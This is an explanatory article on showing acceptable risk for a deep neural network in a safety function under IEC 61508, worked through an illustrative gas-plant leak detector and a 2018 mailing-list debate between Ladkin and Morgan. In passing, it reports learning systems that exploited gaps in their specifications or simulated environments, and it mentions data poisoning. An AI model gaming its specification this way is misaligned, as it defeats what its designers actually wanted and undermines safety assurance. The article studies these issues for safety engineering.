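# Showing that a deep neural network in a safety-critical system poses acceptable risk under IEC 61508

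## What IEC 61508 asks for and what a neural network is

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a protective system acting correctly when something goes wrong. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition in 1998 and the current one in 2010. A third is likely in early 2027, according to *Standards Development*, a web page by The 61508 Association, an industry group. The standard applies to systems such as emergency shutdown systems, railway signalling and machine guards, and some industries have their own standards derived from it, such as IEC 61511 for process plants. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, has for about two decades considered conformance with IEC 61508 when deciding whether to act against a company over an accident, according to *Duty of care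 and engineering functional-safety standards* (Ladkin, 2019).

IEC 61508 was developed around hardware that wears out and programs that people write. A deep neural network is instead a mathematical function with many layers of numerical weights, which a training procedure sets from example data. If the network's output can cause or prevent harm, its developer has to show before installation that the remaining risk is tolerable, but the usual methods for showing this are poorly suited to neural networks.

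### Hazards, risk and the safe state

The example here is a plant that processes flammable gas. A camera watches the pipework, and a neural network classifies each picture as showing a leak or not. If the network classifies a picture as showing a leak, a controller shuts a valve to cut off the gas. Leaks are rare at this plant, but one that isn't stopped can kill. The owner could also fit a conventional gas detector, which responds to the gas itself and has a known, fairly modest reliability. The plant and all its figures are illustrative, but *Overview of IEC 61508 & Functional Safety* (IEC, 2022) lists fire and gas systems among the standard's typical uses.

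The definitions come from Part 4 of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). The *equipment under control* is the machine, plant or vehicle whose dangers someone has to manage, here the gas plant. *Harm* means injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as gas under pressure, and a *hazardous event* is one that may result in harm, such as a leak. Whether a leak hurts anyone depends on who is nearby and whether they can get away in time.

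*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. *Tolerable risk* is the level that people accept in a given context. IEC bases that acceptance on the current values of society, while the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Indian printing of an international technical report on AI and functional safety (ISO/IEC TR 5469), bases it on the current state of the art. IEC defines *safety* as "freedom from unacceptable risk". The technical report uses "freedom from risk which is not tolerable" and credits the phrase to IEC. Under both definitions, a safe plant still carries some risk, and the safety argument is about how much. Ladkin (2011), in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*, describes this approach as novel when the standard appeared, because engineers until then had tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong.

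A *safe state* is a condition of the equipment in which safety is achieved, such as a closed valve in the gas plant. Some equipment, such as a vehicle at speed, stays safe only while something keeps controlling it. A *safety function* brings the equipment to its safe state, or keeps it there, with respect to one specific hazardous event. Closing the valve when gas escapes is one safety function, and venting a vessel when its pressure climbs would be another.

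The camera, the network, the controller and the valve form the plant's *safety pathway*, the chain from sensor to actuator whose outputs can cause or prevent harm. A *dangerous failure* occurs when gas escapes and the valve stays open. If the valve closes when there is no gas in the air, the failure is a *spurious trip*, which usually loses money but doesn't harm anyone. But a shutdown in the wrong situation can itself be critical, as *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) points out, and a trip that creates a hazard also counts as a dangerous failure.

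### From hazard analysis to decommissioning

The standard has seven parts. Part 1 sets general requirements, Part 2 adds requirements for hardware, and Part 3 adds requirements for software. Part 4 defines terms. The other three parts are guidance. Part 5 shows example methods for working out how dependable a safety function must be, Part 6 helps with applying Parts 2 and 3, and Part 7 surveys techniques.

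The standard organises this work into a *safety lifecycle* of sixteen phases, from first concept to decommissioning, with further lifecycles for the electronic system and its software. In the sequence that Ladkin describes, engineers first try to identify every way in which operating the system could cause harm, then assess how bad the outcome could be, and then estimate how likely each path to harm is. The hazard analysis determines what a safety function must do, and the risk assessment determines its *safety integrity*, the required probability that the function does it. In IEC's example, a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar, and this function must reduce the risk by a factor of 150. Design, installation and validation follow, then years of operation and maintenance. If a modification affects safety, the engineers return to an earlier phase.

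The documents produced along the way go into the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Ladkin notes that many people use this term for the documentation of fitness for purpose that IEC 61508 requires.

### The four safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions on four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), of which level 4 is the most demanding. The level applies to the function rather than the device, so "a SIL 2 camera" is only shorthand. Each level sets a range of permitted failure, and the measure depends on how often the function has to act. According to *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), if demands come no more than once a year, engineers use the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD), the average probability that the function fails when needed. If demands come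 more often, or the function acts continuously, they use the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour.

| SIL | Rare demands: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | Frequent or continuous demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

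A SIL 1 function may therefore miss almost one demand in ten, and a SIL 4 function fewer than one in ten thousand. The reciprocal of the PFD is the factor by which the function cuts the frequency of harm. In IEC's own example, a fatal event would happen about once in ten years without protection, and a function with a risk reduction of 80 brings that down to about once in 800 years, with the severity unchanged. (One label on the slide places the factor of 80 in the SIL 2 band. It belongs in SIL 1, which runs from 10 to 100.)

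IEC 61508 sets no target for a single safety-related system below the lower limits in the bottom row, 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, because it treats these as the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. The hourly limit is equivalent to one dangerous failure in about 114,000 years. The standard does not prescribe a level for any particular function, so the developer has to derive it from the risk.

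The gas plant's safety function counts as a low-demand function because leaks require it to act less than once a year, even though the camera delivers pictures all day. If the plant's target were 0.002 failures per demand, the function would have to meet SIL 2.

### Random hardware failures and systematic failures

Hardware fails at random. A contact corrodes or a sensing element burns out at a moment nobody can predict, yet a large population of identical parts fails at a fairly steady rate, and this makes the arithmetic possible. Suppose a device suffers hidden dangerous failures at a constant rate of λ per hour, and technicians test it every τ hours. At a time t after a test, the probability that it has already failed is about λt. Averaging over the whole interval gives

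PFD ≈ λτ / 2

as long as λτ is small. With λ at one in a million per hour and a test once a year (8,760 hours), the PFD is about 0.0044, inside the SIL 2 band. Testing twice as often halves it.

A *systematic failure* follows deterministically from a cause such as a mistake in the specification or design, and recurs under the same conditions. Fixing it requires a change to the design, manufacturing process, procedures or documentation, because an identical replacement part would fail in the same way. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational health and safety, gives the example of a system that fails on one particular combination of inputs because of a design error.

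Software failures are all systematic. Code does not wear out, and a program with a bug gives the same wrong result each time the triggering input arrives, as does a second copy running as a backup. Engineers concentrated on random failures when safety functions were pure hardware, and turned to systematic ones as software took over. The IEC gives the importance of systematic failures as the reason for having SILs, and cites a Health and Safety Executive study of 34 control-system incidents in support. The study traced 44% of them to the specification, 15% to design and implementation, 6% to installation and commissioning, 20% to changes after commissioning, and 15% to operation and maintenance. The sample is small, and 44% of it is only fifteen incidents, but about two thirds of the failures were already present before the systems went into service, and a maintenance schedule for worn parts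 would not have caught them.

This makes the SIL table hard to apply to software. IEC concedes that nobody can in general quantify the probability of systematic failures. The standard instead allows a developer who has met all its requirements for a safety function to claim that the function achieves its target failure measure. According to Adler and Klaes, the numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults, and for software the SIL is used to select development measures from tables. Ladkin objects that the software requirements mostly concern the development process, although the product is what matters in the end, and that nobody has reliably demonstrated that the process causes quality in the product. He was writing about ordinary code, and the difficulty is worse for a neural network because its developers do not work in the way the tables describe.

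### How a network gets its behaviour

A neural network is a function f(x; w). The input x is the picture, as a list of pixel values, and w is the list of weights, often millions of them. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. In the gas plant, the last layer produces a number between 0 and 1, and the controller closes the valve if that number exceeds a threshold, say 0.5.

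Programmers write the code for this arithmetic, but they do not write the weights. They collect pictures with and without leaks, label each one, and run a training algorithm. The weights start at random values. The algorithm puts a batch of pictures through the network, computes a loss L(w) that grows as the outputs depart from the labels, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

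w ← w − η ∇L(w)

where ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight and η sets the size of the step. After many thousands of steps the outputs agree with most of the labels. The code without the weights contains very little about gas leaks, so safety depends on both, as the Bureau of Indian Standards text makes clear.

*Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, a 2020 paper by Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues from Mälardalen University and the aircraft maker Saab, describes how developers usually split their data into three sets. They use the training data to set the weights, the validation data to make choices such as how many layers to use and when to stop training, and the test data to verify the finished network. Because the test data are used for verification, developers have to prepare them separately and carefully. Labelling is slow and people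 make mistakes, and each wrong label in the training data pushes the weights in the wrong direction.

The pressure valve had a specification, 2.6 bar and two seconds, that a technician could check with a gauge. The network has only its training pictures, with no written description of what a leak looks like. If those pictures include no leaks at night, nothing in the training ties the output for a night leak to the right answer. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, repeated observation of common cases can make this worse by steering a model away from rare but real cases, which in a gas plant are the dangerous ones.

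With *offline learning*, the developer completes all training before installation and then freezes the weights. The network is then deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output unless the hardware suffers a random fault. The memory-heavy chips that run networks are fairly prone to such faults. With *online learning*, the weights keep changing in service, so the behaviour drifts away from what the developer tested. The example scheme in the Bureau of Indian Standards text allows online learning only where the AI has no impact on a safety function. Forsberg and colleagues would avoid it in all safety-critical systems because they consider such networks the most vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. The gas plant's network is therefore fixed, and retraining it on new pictures would be a modification under the lifecycle.

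Although a neural network is a fixed, deterministic function, it has too many possible inputs to test them all. Forsberg and colleagues consider a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with 2²⁴ possible colours for each pixel. The number of different possible pictures has almost 1.9 million digits, so any data set covers only a tiny fraction of them. The developer also cannot assume that a picture close to a tested one is safe, because changes too small for a person to notice can turn a correct output into a wrong one, and fog, rain and the limits of the sensor alter every picture a little. Forsberg and colleagues conclude that only a statistical description of the network's function is possible.

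Conventional programs, like neural networks, often have too many possible inputs to test them all. But an engineer can read a conventional program, trace a result back to the lines that produced it, and reason about whole ranges of inputs. The weights of a large network are often too complex for that kind of analysis.

A network's errors are thus systematic failures, because the weights and the picture determine each one, yet the only usable description of them is a frequency. The randomness comes from the weather, the daylight and the shape of the gas cloud, which determine what pictures the camera takes during a leak. For some fraction of leaks, the network's output on those pictures will be wrong. That fraction is the network's contribution to the PFD, and it applies to the conditions under which someone measured it. It may be different at another plant, even with the same weights.

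*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) states that an image classifier in a safety-critical system must meet a maximum failure rate like any other component, and it lists the SIL limits. In 2022, Adler and Klaes put the likelihood of misclassification for common tasks at between 10⁻¹ and 10⁻³, even after developers had applied many of the measures then in use. That range would span SIL 1 and 2 if each misclassified picture meant a missed leak. But a leak lasts for many pictures, so one bad result may do no harm, though fog that spoils one picture is likely to spoil the next. A misclassification rate also counts missed leaks and false alarms together, although the standard treats them very differently.

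## The three options: accept the risk, remove the network, or mitigate

The gas plant's owner needs more than an accurate failure rate to decide whether to install the network. Peter Bernard Ladkin, a professor in Bielefeld who specialises in system safety, gave a rule for this decision in *AI and safety*, an email to the System Safety mailing list on 10 November 2018. Under IEC 61508, he wrote, the developer has to show whether a deep neural network creates an acceptable risk in a particular pathway of a particular system (Ladkin, 2018). If the risk is acceptable, the developer can go ahead. Otherwise, the developer must remove the network or find another way to reduce the risk.

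### The rule as a procedure

The wording is Ladkin's summary, not a clause of the standard, but a developer could expand it into a procedure. Most of the steps have their own clause in Part 1 of IEC 61508. The procedure's inputs are a description of the whole system, the network with its weights frozen, the operating conditions, and the tolerable risk.

1. List the hazardous events that a wrong output could cause or fail to prevent, and trace how the output contributes to each (clause 7.4, hazard and risk analysis).
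2. Work out how much the risk has to fall, and how much of that reduction this pathway has to deliver (clauses 7.5 and 7.6, safety requirements and their allocation).
3. Estimate the risk with the network in place, including the uncertainty in the estimate.
4. Compare the estimate with the target. If it meets the target, go ahead to installation and validation (clauses 7.13 and 7.14).
5. If it does not, remove the network or add a mitigation, and return to step 1 with the changed system.

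Ladkin did not mention returning to step 1, but his rule implies it, because a mitigation changes the system whose risk the developer has to judge. Suppose the gas plant's network fails on 0.01 of demands, five times the illustrative limit of 0.002, and the owner adds a conventional gas detector that can also close the valve. A fault in shared wiring could then disable both devices, and two devices will probably cause more spurious trips than one.

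If the network were removed, the developer would also have to start again. If the gas detector fails on 5% of demands (again an illustrative figure), a plant that relies on it alone misses the target by a factor of 25, and the owner would need further protection.

An older and stricter form of the advice covers the case where no version of the system passes. Harper's 2000 paper, *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, attributes it to Ladkin and three other participants in an earlier email debate. They advised engineers to consider redesigning the system without the AI. If the customer refused, the engineers should try to isolate the AI or interlock it with conventional components, using an ordinary hazard analysis. If no reasonable interlock existed, they should withdraw from the project. If the customer then sued for breach of contract, Ladkin suggested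 that the engineers could cite the British computing society's code of practice, which he read as giving them a positive duty to say when something cannot be done in the current state of the art.

The advice from 2000 does not include accepting the risk as an option. In that debate, Ladkin wrote that nobody had a method for verifying that a system's "intelligence" was free of safety risks, at least not in anything like the way mathematicians verify a program. By 2018 he thought networks with fixed weights might be acceptable, partly because of NASA's flight experiments, and his rule no longer favoured removal over mitigation.

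### Why a network has no risk of its own

Nobody can estimate the probability or severity of harm from a network's weights alone. Suppose the gas plant's owner uses the same network to choose which video clips the maintenance team watches each morning. If it misses a leak, the team doesn't see one clip, but if the network instead decides when to close the valve, missing the same leak can kill someone.

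A plant may contain two pathways through one network. Suppose the controller also uses the network's output to decide when to reopen the valve after a shutdown. A wrong "no leak" result would then restart the flow of gas, whereas in the original pathway it fails to stop the flow. The two functions have different demand rates and consequences, so the developer has to assess each separately.

In the debate that Harper describes, Mike Ellims similarly argued that embedded software creates a hazard only when it interacts with the outside world, so engineers have to consider how its errors affect the whole system. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the *use* of AI, and notes that people asked whether AI is safe commonly answer that it depends on where and how it is used. A supplier therefore cannot sell a network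 that is already safe regardless of the plant. The supplier can provide evidence about the network, but each plant's developer must fit that evidence into an argument about the plant.

### The burden of proof

Under Ladkin's rule, whoever wants to install the network has to show that the risk is acceptable, even if no engineer or regulator has shown that the network is dangerous. This matches how standards work in general. Anyone who claims to follow a standard must fulfil its normative clauses, which are the ones that contain requirements (Ladkin, 2024, *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*). In IEC 61508, these include the hazard and risk analysis in Part 1.

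Ladkin's wording covers networks whose risk the developer has shown to be either acceptable or unacceptable, but the evidence may show neither. The limit for the gas plant's network is failure on 0.002 of demands. Its risk is acceptable if the developer can show that the failure rate is between 0.0002 and 0.001, and unacceptable if the rate is between 0.004 and 0.02. But the evidence may only place the rate between 0.0005 and 0.01, a range that includes the limit.

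The rest of Ladkin's email suggests that, when deciding whether to install a network, he would treat a risk as unacceptable unless the developer had shown it to be acceptable. Airworthiness regulations "require you to show low risk", he wrote, with figures around 10⁻⁹ for control systems, and developers cannot show this for networks that go on learning in service. He rejected such networks for that reason, without claiming that anyone had shown them to be dangerous. A year later, he even remarked that the networks that had worked best in NASA's experiments were the ones that kept learning.

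The two kinds of failure still call for different responses. Once the developer knows that the network misses too many leaks, something in the system has to change, because more testing of the same version won't help. If the range is just too wide, more evidence may be enough, and the network stays out of the pathway while the developer collects it. Adding other protection can also help, because the network then has a less strict figure to meet.

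A strict burden of proof can rule out a network that would make the plant safer. For example, if the plant has one leak in ten years and half of all unstopped leaks kill someone, a fatal event happens about once in 20 years without protection. A network that missed one leak in a hundred would reduce this to once in 2,000 years, still short of a target of once in 10,000 years. Running the plant with no protection would be more dangerous than using the network, and the rule does not permit that either, since the unprotected plant misses the target by a much wider margin. The owner has to find other protection that meets the target or stop running the plant. The network could still run alongside that protection, with no credit for it in the risk calculation, provided that it cannot interfere with the other equipment or create a hazard itself.

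### Morgan's objection

Ladkin wrote down the rule during an argument on a mailing list. Robert Schaefer, a research engineer at MIT, had started the thread the previous evening by posting a link to a database, maintained by the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna, of learning systems that were given a specification and made undesirable choices. Olwen Morgan, another member, welcomed it because she thought that only large lists of such blunders would reveal the situations in which AI specialists overreach. Ladkin was less interested, and quoted a summary of "AI safety" research that included data poisoning and the lack of interpretability. He objected that nothing in the summary connected these topics to harm, and suspected that the researchers were really talking about reliability.

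Morgan replied that Ladkin was focusing on details and missing the larger problem. She argued that the only way to address the problems of AI in critical systems was to build up experience of what can go wrong. She said engineers would struggle even to classify the types of AI failure, and could not devise effective countermeasures until they had done so. Ladkin answered, "Not at all," and offered his rule as another way to address the problems.

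Morgan argued that the great strength of AI is finding solutions people do not find, and that this means it can also create risks people never suspect. All hazard analysis depends on identifying *failure modes*, the particular ways in which something can fail. If an AI system has hazardous failure modes that nobody is aware of, engineers will not mitigate them, which undermines a major part of safety engineering. She therefore wanted to start with a database of incidents in which AI systems had behaved in totally unexpected ways, whether or not the incidents involved dependability.

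Morgan said that the subject was outside her field, but conceded that networks with fixed weights were probably the least risky kind of AI and that engineers might be able to assess them. She worried about everything else, such as large rule-based systems, pattern recognition systems and genetic algorithms (programs that improve candidate solutions by a process modelled on natural selection). The gas plant's network has fixed weights but is also a pattern recognition system, so both her concession and her worry apply to it.

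### Whether hazard analysis needs known failure modes

Morgan's premise is too strong if it refers to failures inside the network. Engineers can start from the outputs instead. The gas plant's network has two possible results, so it can miss a leak or report one that isn't there. It can also give the right result too late, or switch back and forth between the two. An engineer can list these errors without knowing anything about the weights, then trace what each would do to the valve.

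Several safety engineers have proposed methods of this kind. Hume (2024), in the UK Atomic Energy Authority presentation *AI and Functional Safety*, starts with the system's use cases and operating domain and considers how its outputs could foreseeably go wrong. Molloy (2022) adapts the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies prompts such as "no", "late" or "other than" to each part of a design and asks what would follow. The adapted version has prompts for machine-learning perception and the sensor's surroundings, and Molloy tries it in a partial analysis of a road vehicle. For industrial AI, Chambers (2025), in a presentation from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, proposes combining HAZOP with three other established methods, but calls this only a possible first step and notes that it is not necessarily the regulator's policy.

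These methods work best when the outputs are few and simple. A network that steers a vehicle can be wrong in far more ways than one that reports a leak. Even in the gas plant, listing the wrong outputs does not identify their causes, which the developer needs to know to estimate how often the network will miss a leak. An unsuspected cause could make the estimate far too low. It could also defeat a mitigation, for instance if the conditions that hide a gas cloud from the camera also keep the gas away from the detector. Morgan's objection therefore weakens the search for hazards less than the later estimate of risk.

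Other members of the list looked at what the surprising cases in Krakovna's database had in common. Dariusz Walter observed that the systems had exposed gaps in the rules, or in the simulated environments where they learned, seemingly without breaking any explicit rule. Matthew Squair recalled a principle he attributed to the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, that engineers should judge safety against what they want rather than what they specified, because the specification can be wrong. Rob Alexander, of the University of York, added that this problem also arises outside machine learning, which only provides new ways of getting into it.

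The same thing could happen in the gas plant. Suppose all the training pictures of leaks come from staged releases, with a technician standing by the pipe. The network might learn to respond to the technician. It would then score well on test pictures from the same staged releases but miss real leaks when nobody was around. A developer who had read about similar cases would know to look for this. Paul Bennett suggested using AI to generate a wide range of harsh scenarios for testing safety systems, so that developers can find surprises without waiting for incidents.

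### Whether the two positions conflict

Ladkin stated his rule in answer to Morgan's claim that experience of failures is the only way forward, before she made her argument about unsuspected failure modes. His later emails come closer to that argument. In *Failure Modes in ML* (Ladkin, December 2019), he recommended a new classification of machine-learning failures to anyone interested in adapting current methods of analysis. Morgan had said that engineers lacked this sort of classification. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) separates intentional failures, which an attacker causes, from unintentional ones. When another member dismissed the classification as obvious, Ladkin asked him whether he wanted to ignore the work or take it on board.

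Ladkin still thought that Krakovna and other AI safety researchers meant something different by safety than the IEC does. The difference affects which incidents belong in a database. Morgan wanted to include every surprising incident, arguing that nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. The AI Incident Database, which *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) describes, already held more than 1,000 reports by then, but its criterion is narrower. According to iStart's *When AI goes wrong*, it covers situations in which AI systems caused or nearly caused real-world harm. This criterion is closer to Ladkin's idea of safety, but it would exclude a harmless oddity in a laboratory that might have warned the gas plant's developer about the technician.

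Neither kind of database can replace the demonstration that Ladkin's rule requires. Incident reports do not count the times similar systems worked, so they do not give a failure rate. They also come from other systems in other settings. They are useful at the start of the procedure, where they suggest hazards and causes to investigate, and in this respect the two positions describe successive steps. The positions conflict only if Morgan meant that nobody should install any network until a good database exists, which would be needlessly strict for a simple network backed by strong independent protection.

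The burden of proof addresses part of Morgan's worry, because a developer who knows that the failure modes are poorly understood cannot show that the risk is acceptable. It gives less protection against a developer who wrongly believes that the analysis is complete. Ladkin also writes in his 2024 paper that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings resist analysis, and that statistical techniques for evaluating safety-related software are controversial. He does not try to answer what he calls "the big question", which is how to express the safety of such a system in terms of risk.

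## Setting the risk target and the network's share of it

Ladkin's rule compares an estimated risk with a target. The developer derives the gas plant's target of 0.002 failures per demand from an analysis of the plant, done before looking at the network. This target applies to the whole safety pathway, which includes the camera, the controller and the valve as well as the network. The simpler examples above compared the network alone with 0.002, which assumes the other parts never fail. Because they can fail, the network's limit must be lower than 0.002.

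### From a hazardous event to a required risk reduction

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a set of lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the early phases of the safety lifecycle, which lead up to the target. Engineers first draw a boundary around the equipment under control. They leave the safety systems outside it because they don't yet know which ones the plant needs. In the gas plant, they analyse the pipework and the ordinary control system that regulates flow and pressure as if the camera and the network did not exist.

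The engineers then look for hazardous events and their causes, often in a HAZOP workshop. One row of the resulting table might record that gas escapes because a flange has corroded, that the escape could cause a fatal fire, and that nothing yet prevents this. IEC 61508 also requires the analysis to include malevolent and unauthorised actions, such as someone opening a drain valve on purpose or turning the camera to face a wall.

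The next step is to estimate how often the event would occur without protection, by adding up the frequencies of its causes. Suppose corrosion causes 0.06 leaks a year, maintenance errors 0.03 and vehicle impacts 0.01 (all illustrative). The total is 0.1 leaks a year, or one in ten years. If a fault in the ordinary control system could also cause a leak, the owner could not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour (about one failure in 11 years) for that system unless it meets IEC 61508 itself.

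Not every leak kills. The gas has to ignite, and somebody has to be close by and unable to get away. In the example, these conditions together have a probability of 0.5. The owner tolerates one fatal event in 10,000 years, so the calculation is:

0.1 leaks per year × 0.5 = 0.05 fatal events per year

0.0001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.002

Protection therefore has to make fatal events 500 times rarer, so it may fail on at most 0.002 of demands. This puts the safety function in the SIL 2 band, but meeting SIL 2 is not enough, because a function that fails on 0.009 of demands is also in the band and would allow 4.5 fatal events in 10,000 years.

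In the last step, allocation, the engineers decide which measures will deliver the factor of 500. The camera pathway need not provide all of it. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, the IEC 61508 series treats inherently safe design as the first choice, followed by guards and protective devices, and then information for users. If the owner moved a workshop away from the pipework and so halved the chance that a leak kills, the pathway would be allowed to fail on 0.004 of demands. A second detector would also make the pathway's target easier to meet. Lundteigen gives the example of a tank that needs a risk reduction of 2,000. One safety function can provide all of it with a PFD of 0.0005, or a function with a PFD of 0.01 can be combined with another system that fails 5% of the time. Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems are independent, so that a fault in one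 doesn't affect the other.

### How much the target depends on its inputs

The figure of 0.002 depends on an estimate of one leak in ten years, which may be based on very few leaks. If leaks occur once in five years, the permitted PFD halves to 0.001, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Lundteigen chooses the stricter level in borderline cases. She also notes that this kind of calculation includes no margin for uncertainty or lack of knowledge. A careful developer would therefore use a leak frequency from the high end of the plausible range.

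The camera pathway's target also depends on whether the tolerable frequency covers one hazardous event or all of them. Lundteigen reports that the offshore oil and gas industry often limits the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, to once in 10,000 years, and typically sets a limit ten times stricter for each event that could cause such a loss. The gas plant's figure covers only fatal leaks. If it had to cover ten equally dangerous events, each would get a tenth of it, and the camera pathway could fail on at most 0.0002 of demands, which is in the SIL 3 band.

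### Where the tolerable frequency comes from

IEC 61508 does not supply the figure of one in 10,000 years. The annexes to Part 5 (IEC, 2010) explain tolerable risk and give a quantitative method for determining SILs, but they are only informative. Lundteigen writes that authorities, companies or society define the acceptance criteria, depending on the sector. Sometimes an industry skips the calculation and sets the SIL directly. For instance, a Norwegian offshore guideline specifies SIL 2 for the detection part of a gas safety function, from the detector to the unit that sends out the alarm or trip command.

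Laws are usually less specific. The EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act set general safety objectives and leave thresholds to technical standards (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025, *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment...*). The AI Act requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be acceptable but doesn't give a frequency. In Britain, the authorities expect developers to demonstrate safety where necessary, and for established technologies they can normally do this by conforming to standards. Where no suitable standard exists, a developer can argue from first principles, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), a guide from the IET, a British engineering institution. The guide recommends caution where the consequences can be severe and there is uncertainty, as with the gas plant's network.

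Owners and regulators can justify a figure in several ways. The British approach is to make risk *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). It divides risks into three regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing them, and risks in the bottom region are so low that nobody has to reduce them further. For risks in the middle region, the owner must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

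If the gas plant just meets its target and each fatal event kills one person, the expected number of deaths over 20 years is 0.002. A measure that halved the risk would prevent 0.001 deaths, which is worth £2,000 if the owner values preventing a death at £2 million (an illustrative figure). The owner would have to adopt the measure if it cost £1,000, and probably if it cost £3,000, but could refuse it if it cost £200,000.

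*Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), French for "overall at least as good", requires a new system to be at least as safe as a comparable existing one. If the gas plant already relied on the conventional detector alone, a network pathway that performed equally well would satisfy GAMAB, even though the detector falls far short of the plant's target. The strictness of GAMAB therefore depends on how safe the existing system is, and the criterion can't be applied if no comparable system exists. A related idea, the *positive risk balance*, compares a machine with the people who now do the job, as when developers of automated vehicles compare their vehicles with human drivers.

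*Minimum endogenous mortality* (MEM) starts from the risk of death that people already face and requires that a technical system not add significantly to it. Railway engineers commonly take 2 in 10,000 a year as the baseline, roughly the death rate of the safest age group, and allow a new system to add a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year for each person. If ten people shared the gas plant's risk equally and each fatal event killed one of them, the plant's target would allow each person this much added risk. If only two people worked there, each would face five times as much, so a limit on fatal events that looks strict can still leave a few workers badly exposed.

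### Combining a number with best practice

In an article for KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, Adler and Klaes describe a safety argument for AI with two independent lines of argument. The first is meant to show that the developer has reduced the risk as far as practicable, by choosing the most effective combination of measures and implementing them as well as possible, taking cost into account. The second provides quantitative evidence that the reduction is sufficient.

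The quantitative line and the ALARP line each cover a weakness in the other. Suppose the best network that anyone can build for this plant misses one leak in 200. Its developer may have done everything practicable, but the quantitative line still rules the network out because its failure rate of 0.005 exceeds the limit for the whole pathway. Now suppose another developer's network just meets the limit, and a cheap change would halve its misses. The quantitative line would let the developer ignore that change, but the ALARP line requires it.

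The two lines also need different evidence. Records showing that the developer compared several designs and added training data until the gains became small support the claim of best practice. The failure rate has to come from the test data, and even a good test result doesn't show that the developer looked for easy improvements.

An explicit numerical limit on the network's failures also helps with a problem that Wolny and colleagues report in some safety cases. These cases divide the claim that a system is sufficiently safe into claims that the training data are good enough and that the model is correct enough, but the standard for each depends on the other. The limit at least specifies what the data and the model must achieve together.

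### Dividing the budget along the pathway

The gas plant's pathway fails if any one of its elements fails. When the probabilities are small, the PFD of the pathway is therefore close to the sum of the PFDs of its elements:

PFD(pathway) ≈ PFD(camera) + PFD(network) + PFD(controller) + PFD(valve)

Part 6 of IEC 61508 gives formulas for calculating the hardware contributions, and The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) applies the simplified versions to a typical low-demand function. An illustrative division of the gas plant's budget might look like this:

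| Element | Share of the PFD | Failures that the share has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.0002 | Electronic faults, a dirty lens, a camera knocked out of position |
| Network | 0.0010 | Leaks in view that the network does not report in time |
| Controller | 0.0001 | Faults in the electronics that command the valve |
| Valve | 0.0007 | A valve that sticks, closes too slowly or doesn't seal |
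| Whole pathway | 0.0020 | |

The network may therefore miss one leak in 1,000, rather than one in 500. Even this allowance depends on good maintenance of the valve. At the failure rate used earlier, one in a million per hour, a valve tested only once a year would have a PFD more than twice the budget for the whole pathway. Testing it every eight weeks reduces its PFD to 0.00067, just within its share. More frequent tests would leave slightly more of the budget for the network, but the network's share could not exceed 0.002 even with hardware that never failed.

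Engineers usually leave conventional software out of this sum because they rely on the development rules to keep the effect of its systematic failures negligible, as Lundteigen explains. Doing the same for the network would mean entering zero for the element most likely to miss a leak. Giving the network a share instead makes the developer state how many missed leaks are tolerable.

The SIL 2 requirement for the whole function also restricts how engineers may design each device and its software. The budget cannot cover leaks outside the camera's view. If one leak in 100 started behind a tank, the pathway would fail on at least 1% of demands, however good the network was. The figure of 0.1 leaks a year must therefore include only leaks within view, and leaks elsewhere need their own analysis and protection.

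### Which of the network's errors are hazardous

The network classifies pictures, but its share of the budget is expressed as a fraction of leaks. To connect the two, the developer has to know what the controller does with each result, because many wrong outputs do not lead to an unsafe action. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) defines a safety-related failure as a wrong output that can lead to an unsafe action because later processing does not compensate for it well enough.

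Suppose, for illustration, that the camera takes one picture a second, the controller closes the valve after three "leak" results in a row, and the valve must receive the command within ten seconds of the start of a leak. One missed picture does no harm. The hazardous error is a run of ten results during a leak that never contains three "leak" results in a row. A network that is wrong on every third picture would miss every leak, despite classifying two thirds of the pictures correctly. Another network with the same accuracy might make all its errors during a few leaks and catch the rest. Accuracy per picture therefore doesn't show whether the network is within its share of the risk target.

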